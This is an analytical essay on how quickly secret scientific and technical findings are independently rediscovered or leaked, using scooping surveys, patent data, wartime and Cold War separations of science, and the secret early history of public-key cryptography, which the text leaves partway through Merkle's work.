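Patented inventions are often closer than academic papers to what companies and governments want to hide. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the 6.3 million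 successful applications from roughly the same period, allowing for the time a decision takes, and gets a rate of 0.02 percent.

That is about a hundredth of the figures for scientific papers. Clancy counts every decision as simultaneous invention, even the 3.5 percent in which the Patent Office found no interference. But an interference occurs only if both inventors apply for a patent and officials notice the conflict. An inventor who finds a rival's patent before applying will usually give up, and one who keeps the invention as a trade secret never appears in the records.

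Cotropia and Schwartz used a much looser measure. They looked at 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had cited about 14 percent of them when rejecting someone else's application, filed between 2008 and 2017, as not new. Many of the rejections were for partial overlaps, and applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow their claims. Clancy adjusts for this using data on how many applications fail altogether, and estimates that at most about 8 percent of patents were reinvented over the decade.

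Even the 8 percent may include people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to get a slightly different version approved. A change in the law gives some idea of how many didn't know. In 2000 the Patent Office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them private until it granted a patent. By Clancy's account, Lück and colleagues found that earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones by 5 to 15 percent. So some inventors were duplicating work because they couldn't see the pending applications, but most conflicts had other causes.

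The main counts measure different events over different periods, which accounts for much of the disagreement between them.

| Source | What counts | Period in which a rival could appear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current project already scooped | Start of the project to the survey | 1.2% |
| Hill and Stein | Finished structure scooped | Usually 2 to 6 months | 2.9% |
| Hill and Stein | New structure with a rival team also finished | Usually 2 to 6 months | 7.7% |
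| Painter and colleagues | New word introduced by two or more papers | One calendar year | 5.6% |
| Interference decisions | Two applicants in a formal dispute | While both claims were in contention | 0.02% |
| Cotropia and Schwartz | Patent cited in a later rejection for lack of novelty | About ten years | 14% |

The protein figures are the most useful for estimating how long secrets last, because the teams had finished the same work and could not see each other's results. But the figures come from one field, and they average important and unimportant proteins together.

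### Important problems attract more rivals

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, structural biologists already knew that the virus's spike protein mattered. The first paper to describe its structure received more than 10,000 citations in five years. A team that had solved the structure in early 2020 and kept it secret would have had good reason to expect another team to solve it soon.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein tested whether this holds for proteins in general. To measure importance independently of how a project turned out, they predicted each structure's citations from what a scientist could have known before starting, including the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of earlier papers about it. More than 10 percent of the structures with the highest predicted citations were in races, compared with less than 6 percent of those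 with the lowest.

That difference is probably an underestimate. The predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how structures ranked by citations, so each group must have contained many proteins whose importance was predicted wrongly. The count of races also leaves out rivals at earlier stages. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Many of those deposits will have been follow-up work, however, so this doesn't mean that 50 times as many teams were racing to be first.

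Other evidence also suggests that researchers working on important problems are more likely to have competitors. Papers in Hill and Stein's races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers in the archive. Hagstrom found that scientists whose work was often cited were more likely to have been scooped. In Cotropia and Schwartz's data, examiners were more likely to cite valuable patents against later applications, with value measured by citations, lawsuits or whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees. The patent evidence is the weakest of the three, because examiners may know valuable patents better, and more people try to imitate them. Brian Potter, in the essay excerpted on (Roughly) Daily, gives older examples of important problems that many inventors tried to solve, including rusting steel, lamps that set off fires in mines and the smoke from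 gunpowder.

Researchers also expect more competition on important problems, and work faster when they expect it. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told it would probably appear in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for those told to expect a mid-ranking journal. Both estimates are probably too high, given how much scientists overestimate the risk of a scoop. Respondents said they would finish in 11 months if told a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if told a rival was unlikely. Hill and Stein then surveyed 8,237 researchers across several sciences and found the same two patterns in every field, although importance had a weaker effect on expected competition outside structural biology.

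### Findings worth hiding

People seldom hide results they think are unimportant, so withheld findings should include a larger share of important ones than the scientific literature does. Important findings tend to attract rivals, so a forecaster who used the 2 to 3 percent that Clancy suggests for ordinary papers would probably overestimate how long such secrets last. For important papers, Clancy uses 10 percent a year as an illustration, but he did not measure it.

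Some withheld findings will have fewer people pursuing them than their importance suggests. A government laboratory may have materials or equipment that almost nobody else can get, whereas structural biologists around the world use similar methods. Outsiders may also have little reason to work on a problem if an army is the only customer for the solution.

Other researchers may also not know there is anything important to find. Hill and Stein note that their result depends on researchers agreeing in advance about which projects are promising. Such agreement is realistic for a list of unsolved proteins, but less so for work that opens a new line of research. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. If the only scientist working on the subject gives up, it may be a very long time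 before anyone else tries.

This makes it hard for people with a secret to judge how many rivals they have. They can see why the result matters because they already know it, but outsiders have to decide whether to look for it without that knowledge. A chemist who sets out to make a better battery and succeeds can assume that many others are trying too. If the chemist instead finds a reaction by accident while working on something obscure, it may be just as valuable, but there may be nobody else looking for it.

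## How is a rate of simultaneous discovery turned into an expected delay?

A chemist who can't tell how many rivals are close behind can still start from the average for similar work. Calculating it requires the share of projects in which someone else gets the result first and the length of time in which that could have happened.

### From a share to a delay

If rivals overtake a share *p* of projects within a window of *w* years, the remaining share, 1 − *p*, are not overtaken in that time. If outsiders have the same chance *p* of reaching a withheld finding in every window, the chance that it stays secret for two windows is (1 − *p*)². The chance that it stays secret for *t* years, which contain *t*/*w* windows, is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*w*).

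It is easier to work with a yearly rate, *r*, which is the rediscovery rate:

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *w*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* is small, *r* is very nearly *p*/*w*. The median delay is the time by which half of such secrets have ended, so setting the chance of survival to one half gives

median delay = ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.69 / *r*

The mean delay is longer, at 1/*r*, because a few secrets last a very long time.

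Clancy estimated from Hagstrom's survey that the chance of being scooped is 2.5 percent per project. If a project takes a year, *r* is 0.0253 and the median delay is about 27 years. At 10 percent a year, Clancy's illustration for important papers, *r* is 0.105 and the median is 6.6 years. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a quick approximation of the median, in this case 28 and 7 years.

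| Chance of rediscovery per year | A quarter have ended after | Median delay | A quarter last longer than | Still secret after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 36 years | 86 years | 173 years | 85% |
| 2.5% | 11 years | 27 years | 55 years | 60% |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 12% |

The 0.8 percent rate comes from Clancy's upper estimate for patents, 8 percent over a decade, and he hesitates to put much weight on it. The table also shows that even an exact rate can't closely predict how long one secret will last. At 2.5 percent a year, half of secrets end between 11 and 55 years, a quarter end sooner, and a quarter last longer.

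Clancy did the calculation by multiplying yearly chances. He imagined a researcher who needs a year to take an idea from conception to publication and has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being scooped in that year. If the researcher drops the idea, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. If the project takes two years instead, the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. He assumed that the rate is constant and that all ideas are alike, and named both assumptions as weaknesses.

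The window makes an even larger difference in Hill and Stein's protein data. Their share for new structures, 7.7 percent, is about three times Clancy's 2.5 percent, but their window was usually only two to six months. A six-month window gives a rate of 0.16 a year and a median delay of 4.3 years, and a two-month window gives 0.48 and 1.4 years. These delays are 6 to 19 times shorter than the one from Clancy's share. Neither delay is a safe forecast, because both extrapolate from a few months of evidence to a period of years.

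### Why recorded gaps are so short

Publication keeps slower rivals out of the record. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?*, describes a model of this by his fellow computer scientist Ken Regan. News of a proof takes a time *u* to spread, and later proofs don't count as independent. If rivals would find the proof at a rate *r*, the chance that one of them does so in time to share the credit is

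1 − e^(−*ru*)

This reverses the earlier conversion, with *u* as the window. In Regan's worked example, the rivals together would produce one proof every twenty years on average, and news takes three months to spread, so the chance of shared credit is about 1.2 percent.

A second discovery enters the record only if it comes within the publication lag *u*, so no recorded gap can be longer than *u*. If the rate of rediscovery, *r*, is low, a recorded second discovery is about equally likely to fall at any point in that period, so the average recorded gap is about half of *u*. Under the same model, the exact average is 1/*r* − *u*/(e^(*ru*) − 1).

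| Rediscovery rate per year | Mean delay if the finding stayed secret | Findings with a recorded second discoverer | Average recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 6.0 months |
| 0.025 | 40 years | 2.5% | 6.0 months |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 9.5% | 5.9 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 63% | 5.0 months |

The mean delay changes by a factor of a thousand from the top row to the bottom, while the average gap changes by a month. The third column is therefore more informative than the average gap. A historian who found that co-discoverers in some field were typically six months apart would learn how long its journals take to publish, but almost nothing about how long its secrets would last.

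Simonton makes a similar point in a 1986 paper, which he summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*. When he added a restriction for communication to a random model of discovery, the multiples it produced became roughly simultaneous. Near-ties can therefore arise when discoveries occur at random and news of the first prevents later ones, even if the times aren't especially ripe.

When a publication doesn't reach the next discoverer, the gap between discoveries can be very long. Johannes Kepler classified a family of tilings of the plane in 1619. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) counts at least three rediscoveries, by Paul Robin in 1887, the mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. The first gap, of 268 years, shouldn't be treated as a typical delay, since few people can have been looking for the result in most of those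 years, but nobody would have inferred from a list of near-simultaneous discoveries that such a gap was possible.

### Easy and hard findings

The formulas so far give every finding the same rate. Suppose instead that 10 percent of withheld findings are easy, with a rate of 0.5 a year, and the other 90 percent are hard, with a rate of 0.01. The share still secret after *t* years is then

0.1 × e^(−0.5*t*) + 0.9 × e^(−0.01*t*)

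In the first year, outsiders rediscover about 39 percent of the easy findings and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 4.8 percent of all findings. The easy ones soon run out and rediscovery slows, so the median delay is 59 years, and 74 percent of the findings stay secret for 20 years. A forecaster who assumed that the first-year rate would stay constant would predict a median delay of 14 years, with only 37 percent staying secret for 20.

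| Year | Still secret at the start | Easy findings among those | Rediscovered during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 2nd | 95% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| 6th | 86% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 11th | 82% | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 21st | 74% | almost none | 1.0% |

The overall rate in this example falls only because the secrets that remain are increasingly the hard ones, not because any individual secret becomes safer as it ages. Demographers see the same effect in death rates, since the frailest members of a population tend to die first. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows that two groups with constant rates can produce a falling rate overall, and applies the idea to oil exploration. The largest and most accessible fields tend to be found early, so each new barrel takes more effort to find even if geologists are improving.

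A rate measured over a few months, like the one for proteins, is dominated by easy findings and will make long delays look rarer than they are. A rate measured only from old secrets has the opposite bias. A government that looked only at secrets it had already kept for ten years would find that about 1 percent of them stop being secret each year, and might expect the same of a new secret. In the example, a new secret is nearly five times as likely as that to stop being secret in its first year.

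Averaging the rates also gives the wrong mean delay. The easy findings have a mean delay of 2 years and the hard ones 100, so the mean for all of them is about 90 years. The average rate at the start is 0.059 a year, which would give a delay of only 17 years. Whenever rates are unequal, the delay calculated from the average rate is too short.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that real rates are very unequal. They compared four collections of multiples: Merton's 264 cases, a set of 1,434 that Simonton assembled, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 breakthroughs identified partly from citations. All four had a long tail of discoveries with many discoverers, the same excess that Price's model did not explain in the historical lists. Unequal rates would explain the tail, but so would discoverers influencing one another.

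### When the tools arrive

The rate for a single finding can also rise. In Regan's model, a theorem never gets easier to prove. Several readers objected to this in the comments on Lipton's post, including the mathematician Tim Gowers, who argued that problems often go from hopeless to reasonable because other results supply new tools.

The objection could explain why Lipton thought second proofs were more common, in the fields he knew best, than the post predicted. The five problems that he and Regan dated had stayed open for 27 years on average. They rounded this to 25 and treated it as the typical wait for a proof. Allowing a year for news to spread, they predicted that about 4 percent of prominent theorems would have a second independent proof. If the necessary tools had existed for only the last two of the 25 years, the rate of proofs at the end would have been closer to 0.5 a year than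 0.04, and the chance of a second proof within a year would have been 39 percent.

A case from knot theory, contributed by another reader, fits this explanation. In the autumn of 1984, a journal received four announcements of the same new method for telling knots apart within roughly a few days, all drawing on work by Vaughan Jones. The reader thought mathematicians could easily have found the method in the 1960s by a different route. If so, the rate was close to zero for about twenty years and then very high for a few months.

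Whitty calls a result like Jones's an "unlocking idea", but such ideas don't always lead to discoveries so quickly. Around 2003, three independent proofs appeared of a theorem about Moufang loops, which are algebraic structures resembling groups. All three depended on a classification from 1987, so a forecaster who expected the proofs as soon as the classification appeared would have been wrong by about sixteen years.

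For a changing rate, the survival formula must add up the rate over the secret's whole life:

chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the rate from the start to year *t*

When the rate changes over time, multiplying the latest rate by the elapsed time gives wrong answers, and sometimes impossible ones. Grimes (2016) did this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which models how long conspiracies last before a member talks. In one example, with 5,000 conspirators who gradually die, the chance that somebody had already leaked the secret rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes summed the rate over time instead, so the chance could only rise. His main conclusions did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

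If the rate of rediscovery rises over time, secrets won't last as long as a constant-rate forecast predicts, whereas a mixture of easy and hard findings makes them last longer. Suppose the rate for a finding starts at 0.01 a year and climbs steadily by 0.01 each year. Outsiders would rediscover about 1.5 percent of such findings in the first year. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would then predict a median delay of 46 years, but the true median is about 11. One year of data can't distinguish a rising rate from a mixture, so the forecaster can't tell whether the prediction is too long or too short.

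Several years of data may not settle it either. Vaupel and Yashin show that if the rate is rising for one group and zero for another, the overall rate can rise and then fall. The secrets still at risk would then be in more danger every year, even while the average rate across all surviving secrets was falling.

How long a problem was open before the first discovery is a poor guide to how soon someone else will solve it. When someone solves a problem that has been open for fifty years, that is evidence that the tools to solve it now exist. If those tools are public, the relevant rate is the one since they became available, which may be much higher than one discovery in fifty years. If the discoverer had to invent the tools and has also kept them secret, others still have to repeat that work, and the old rate may be more accurate.

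### How many people are searching?

If *n* teams are looking for a finding and each has the same small rate *q* of reaching it, the rates add:

*r* = *n* × *q*

If twenty teams each have a discovery rate of 0.005 a year, the combined rate *r* is 0.1 a year and the median delay is about 7 years. With five teams it is about 28 years. Doubling the number of teams halves the delay, as long as they work separately and are equally capable.

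These conditions can fail badly. Whitty suggests that a mathematical tool can be so difficult that only a small, well-coordinated group uses it, which makes duplicate discoveries unlikely. His example is a conjecture about colouring the edges of graphs that two sets of mathematicians made independently around 1977. Tom Fowler, a doctoral student of one of the leading experts on such a tool, proved it in 1998 with a long, computer-assisted argument. Whitty thinks the chance of a simultaneous proof was very remote. Very few of the many people who could have made the conjecture could also have proved it, so *n* has to count only the people able to take the last step.

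### Adding leaks

Let *m* now stand for the leak rate, rather than the average number of attempts in Price's model. If leaks and rediscoveries happen independently and at constant rates, the rates add, so

mean delay = 1 / (*r* + *m*)

and rediscovery is what ends a share *r* / (*r* + *m*) of the secrets. Take a rediscovery rate of 0.025 a year, which would give a mean delay of 40 years without leaks. A leak rate of 0.1 cuts it to 8 years. If the holder then managed to halve the rediscovery rate, the mean would rise only to about 9 years, so a leaky organisation gains very little by slowing its rivals down.

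A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but it advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. The two figures are consistent. A mean of five years implies a combined rate of 0.2 a year. At that rate, about 18 percent of secrets end in the first year, which is a considerable risk for vital information, and only 37 percent last five years.

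The five-year guess covered independent discovery, spying and other losses together, so estimating the rediscovery rate from it requires an assumption about how many secrets are lost in other ways. If the rediscovery rate were 0.025 a year, seven in eight secrets would end in some other way, and if it were 0.1, half would.

The leak rate depends on how many people know the secret. FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to American classification practice, treats the chance that an adversary obtains a secret through unauthorised disclosure as proportional to that number. It makes an exception for overheard conversations between project members, because the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

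Grimes estimated the yearly chance that a person who knows a secret will leak it, using three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million. If 100 people know a secret, the leak rate is therefore between 0.0004 and 0.024 a year, and the upper figure is close to the rediscovery rate for an ordinary paper. Grimes deliberately used large staff numbers, which lowers the estimates, but he included only scandals that came to light, which raises them. People may also be more willing to expose wrongdoing than a technical method.

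When a secret project recruits potential rivals, it lowers the rediscovery rate but raises the leak rate. Suppose twenty outside teams have a combined rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year, and the project hires ten of them, each with twenty people. The rediscovery rate falls to 0.05, but 200 more people now know the secret. At Grimes's highest estimate, they add about 0.05 to the leak rate, and the mean delay stays at about 10 years. At his lowest, they add less than 0.001, and the delay nearly doubles. Estimates of how often people leak are too imprecise to show whether the recruitment would help.

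### Does every rediscovery matter?

A secrecy regime usually aims to keep a finding from particular people, such as a hostile army or criminals. Let *d* be the share of rediscoverers who are dangerous in this sense, and *s* the share of the others who publish. If the dangerous people read what the others publish, the finding reaches them at a rate of

*r* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*)

Suppose the rediscovery rate is 0.1 a year and one rediscoverer in five is dangerous. If all the harmless ones publish, every rediscovery ends the delay, and the median delay is about 7 years. If half of them publish, it is about 12 years, and if none do, about 35. Whether harmless rediscoverers publish can therefore affect the delay more than the number of dangerous ones does. Academics normally publish as soon as they can, but a company may keep a useful method secret, and someone who finds a software flaw in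 order to exploit it has an obvious reason not to disclose it.

The formula also leaves out the risk of leaks from rediscoverers who keep quiet. Each one becomes another holder of the secret, with staff who may leak it and security that the first holder can't inspect or improve. If every holder has the same leak rate *m*, three holders have a combined rate of 3*m*. The total leak rate therefore tends to rise the longer a secret lasts, but the first holder can't count the others and will keep using *m* in the calculation.

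## What happens when research communities cannot read each other's work?

Wars and political divisions sometimes cut groups of scientists off from each other for years, so publication on one side can't stop the other from repeating a discovery. If discoveries are close to inevitable, each group should keep repeating the other's discoveries. Clancy uses two such separations, the First World War and the Cold War, to check what the low rates of scooping imply over longer periods.

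### The First World War

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and North America read the same journals and met at the same congresses. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when the First World War divided them into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany.

Researchers measured journal delays from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue when it arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their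 former enemies until 1926.

Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in about 35,000 papers published between 1905 and 1930. They report that citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from the author's own country, which rose. Their estimates imply that the enemy share fell from about 26 percent of references before the war to about 7 percent at its lowest, and averaged about 14 percent after 1914, so the separation was serious but incomplete. Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers as usual, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer work, not that they refused to cite it.

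Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles to find out whether the two camps also began to work on different topics. They used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that treats words as related if they tend to occur in similar contexts. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from its own country, from allied countries and from the enemy camp. After 1914, similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to titles from the paper's own country. Similarity to allied titles did not change significantly. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, made little difference.

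The two camps clearly diverged, but this is only moderate evidence against inevitability. Some of the similarity before the war must have come from scientists following up one another's papers, and that similarity would have disappeared even if both camps were still making the same discoveries. Titles also show a paper's topic better than its findings.

American biochemists had often cited leading German research, while American biologists had relied mostly on American work. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Scientists who had depended on the enemy's best work also produced less research of the kind that earned Nobel Prize nominations. Losing access should have done less damage if they could easily have rediscovered the missing results.

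### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how Soviet mathematics developed largely apart from Western mathematics between 1922 and 1992. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, and one of the charges was that he saved his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. The authorities also read their letters to and from abroad.

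By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union specialised in quite different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one on integral equations, and only 0.06 in statistics. Some of these differences had practical causes. Soviet computer scientists lacked money for equipment, and statisticians risked political trouble because their work could involve sensitive data.

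Borjas and Doran think Soviet and American mathematicians specialized in different fields mainly because of historical accident. Andrey Kolmogorov began producing important results on probability in the 1930s and attracted brilliant students to Moscow. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, founded the field of symplectic topology. Americans did far less work in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed key ideas in the 1950s about the topology of manifolds, which are curved spaces of any dimension. Their students and collaborators produced research that, according to Borjas and Doran, Soviet mathematicians "never replicated". That is too strong, since Sergei Novikov of Moscow won a Fields Medal in 1970 for work on manifolds, but fewer people worked on the subject in the Soviet Union.

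When contact resumed around 1990, some Americans found that Soviet mathematicians had methods unknown to them. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even for papers written before the Soviet collapse, the share was 40 percent higher than the earlier trend predicted.

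American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, so much of the older Soviet work was available in English, but many Americans seem not to have read it. Unread papers are almost as useful as secret ones for testing whether others will make the same discovery. In 1959 Soviet rockets detected a radiation belt around the Earth, and translated journals reported it in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962 NASA announced the same belt as a new discovery by a satellite it had launched in August 1961.

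More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 of them went to the United States. The Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of mathematics grew much. One might expect American mathematics to have flourished if the emigrants had brought many important results that Americans lacked. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have reached the United States, or that Americans may have discovered them independently. Output figures are not enough to confirm either explanation, because the number of jobs and journal pages limits total output, however good the new ideas are.

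### How many results did both sides find?

Neither Iaria and colleagues nor Borjas and Doran counted how many of the most important results the separated groups duplicated. Clancy proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that had not reached the West and checking how many had a Western counterpart.

Such a count could distinguish between the rates he considers for ordinary and important papers. The table shows how many findings the other side would repeat within 12 years and within 30 years. Twelve years is roughly the length of the First World War and the boycott together.

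| Chance per year that the other side repeats a finding | Repeated within 12 years | Repeated within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 14% | 31% |
| 2.5% | 26% | 53% |
| 5% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% | 72% | 96% |

The usual annual rates of rediscovery, 2.5 percent for an ordinary finding and 10 percent for an important one, cover all of a discoverer's rivals, including those on the discoverer's own side. If half of the rivals are on that side, the rates for the other side are 1.25 and 5 percent. The chance that the other side has made the same finding within 30 years would then be about 3 in 10 for an ordinary finding and 8 in 10 for an important one.

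Anyone doing the count would face the usual problem of deciding when two results are the same. Choosing papers by citations could also make duplication look rarer than it was, because Western mathematicians would tend to cite the Western version of a duplicated result.

### Patents under secrecy orders

A secrecy order resembles a withheld finding more closely, because it hides a single invention while other research continues in the open. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to withhold a patent and forbid the applicant from disclosing the invention if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022) used archival records to trace what happened to these inventions in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25.

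Patent examiners sent applications related to national defence to a special office, where staff from four wartime agencies reviewed them. A single recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. One reviewer said he considered whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. In the peak years, orders covered 61 percent of radar patents and 71 percent of cryptography patents. Applicants could not appeal, and anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945 and kept fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

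Gross found words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, and tracked their use in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents remained rare until 1945, when their use jumped. The secrecy orders therefore seem to have prevented most leaks. But independent inventors may have rediscovered the secret inventions without appearing in this data. They might have used different words, and any who applied for an American patent would probably have received a secrecy order too.

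Because the government lifted most secrecy orders at the same time, inventions filed early in the war stayed secret longer. For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent. Gross used the difference in how long patents stayed secret to measure how secrecy affected later invention, comparing secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among companies without contracts with the main wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940. The early patents lost citations mainly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and the difference then faded.

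Gross interprets this as a "lost generation" of inventions, which suggests that others did not build on the secret work until they could read it. But if someone had rediscovered a secret invention, later patents might have cited the rediscoverer instead, so the missing citations don't rule out rediscovery.

The secrecy orders may also have reduced the number of potential rediscoverers. Companies that received many orders in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they did less research, because patenting fell most at small companies, and large ones would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

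Gross does not report how many people applied to patent an invention already under a secrecy order. The Patent Office could have known, because it still considered secret applications in disputes between rival inventors. A count of those disputes would be one of the most direct measures of the rediscovery rate, because the second applicant could not have read the first application. Officials could also lift an order early if the enemy had comparable technology. They seldom did so before 1945, but this is little evidence that rediscoveries were rare, because officials preferred to "play it safe".

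### Duplication that earlier publication prevented

A 2000 rule change in the United States made most patent applications public after 18 months rather than at grant. Researchers have used it to count conflicting applications, though for a much milder kind of secrecy. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) counted how often examiners cited each patent when rejecting claims in later applications as already known or obvious, in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*.

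Lück and colleagues compared patents filed in the month before the change with those filed in the month after. The later patents caused about 10 to 13 percent fewer rejections in the United States and 5 to 10 percent fewer in Europe. Two other methods gave reductions of about 7 percent and 3 to 5 percent. Applicants who sought no foreign patent could opt out of early publication. When the researchers matched the patents of those who opted out with similar earlier ones, they found no reduction, which makes it more likely that publication itself caused the fall.

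Secrecy therefore leads to some duplication, as Brannigan and Wanner's argument about communication predicts, but the amount seems small. The percentages are shares of conflicts, and most patents never cause one. If examiners cite about 14 percent of patents against later applications, as in Cotropia and Schwartz's data, a tenth of those is 1 or 2 percent of all patents. If the old rule kept applications private for an extra year on average, the rediscovery rate would be 1 or 2 percent a year, close to the rate for ordinary scientific papers.

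This rough estimate could be too high or too low. Many inventors don't read patent applications, so publication could not have stopped them from duplicating one. Others may have continued the same research and reworded their claims. The estimate also averages across all patents. Before matching, Lück and colleagues found that patents whose applicants chose secrecy caused more conflicts than others, probably because the inventions were especially important. That fits the evidence from proteins that important findings attract more rivals.

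### Missing details or missing fields?

This evidence could mean that separated groups diverge, so many findings have no second discoverer for decades. Clancy leans towards the view that the groups differ in detail but converge on the main results. He compares knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere.

The Soviet case doesn't fit that picture easily, because the two countries differed for decades in how much they knew about whole areas of mathematics. Those areas grew from new lines of research that a few people opened. The radiation belt was different, since anyone who sent a suitable instrument high enough would have found it. Separated groups will probably make the same discoveries when they are already asking the same questions, but much less often when only one of them has thought of the question.

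Someone who withholds a single result should expect less protection than these separations gave. Outsiders can still read everything else in the field, so they can find the missing result more easily than Soviet mathematicians could reproduce an American speciality. A government that hides a whole field, as some did with codes and nuclear weapons, also deprives outsiders of the related results they would build on. The losses of the American biochemists suggest that lacking those results can slow outsiders considerably.

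## How long did governments' secret discoveries stay ahead of outsiders?

Codes and nuclear weapons are also the fields where governments have released the best records for dating secret discoveries. In a handful of cases, documents show both when someone made a discovery in secret and when an outsider made the same discovery. We can measure the gap directly in these cases, whereas the estimates from scooping had to extrapolate from a few months of evidence to many years.

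### Public-key cryptography

In the 1960s armed forces had to deliver vast quantities of secret keys to the people who encrypted and decrypted their messages. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable, because a recipient who shared no secret with the sender seemed no better placed than an eavesdropper. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone line on which the recipient adds noise to hide the caller's voice and subtracts it afterwards, so the caller doesn't need to know any secret. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work in a similar way, and proved within minutes that it could.

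In January 1970, James Ellis wrote a secret report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proving that what is now called public-key encryption was possible. In this system, the recipient gives out one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it.

Ellis had proved only that such a system could exist, using lookup tables far too large to build. He was weak in number theory and left the search for a practical method to his colleagues. Clifford Cocks described one in November 1973, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which is all that anyone needs to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the primes, which an eavesdropper could not practically recover from the product.

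Two months later, Malcolm Williamson proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He afterwards proposed a simpler way for two people to agree on a key. Both start from the same public number. Each raises it to a secret power, divides the result by a large number and sends the other the remainder. Each then repeats the calculation on the number they receive, using the same secret power as before, which gives both people the same key, one an eavesdropper cannot easily calculate. Williamson did not write up this simpler method until August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, where he explained that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his earlier method was secure.

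By then several Americans were working on the same problem. Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed it as a project for a computer security course in the autumn of 1974. When the instructor rejected it, Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea, as he recounts in *Public-Key Cryptography*. His method sends the recipient a large set of puzzles, each containing a different key. The recipient solves one and replies with its label, but an eavesdropper has to solve many puzzles to find the right one.

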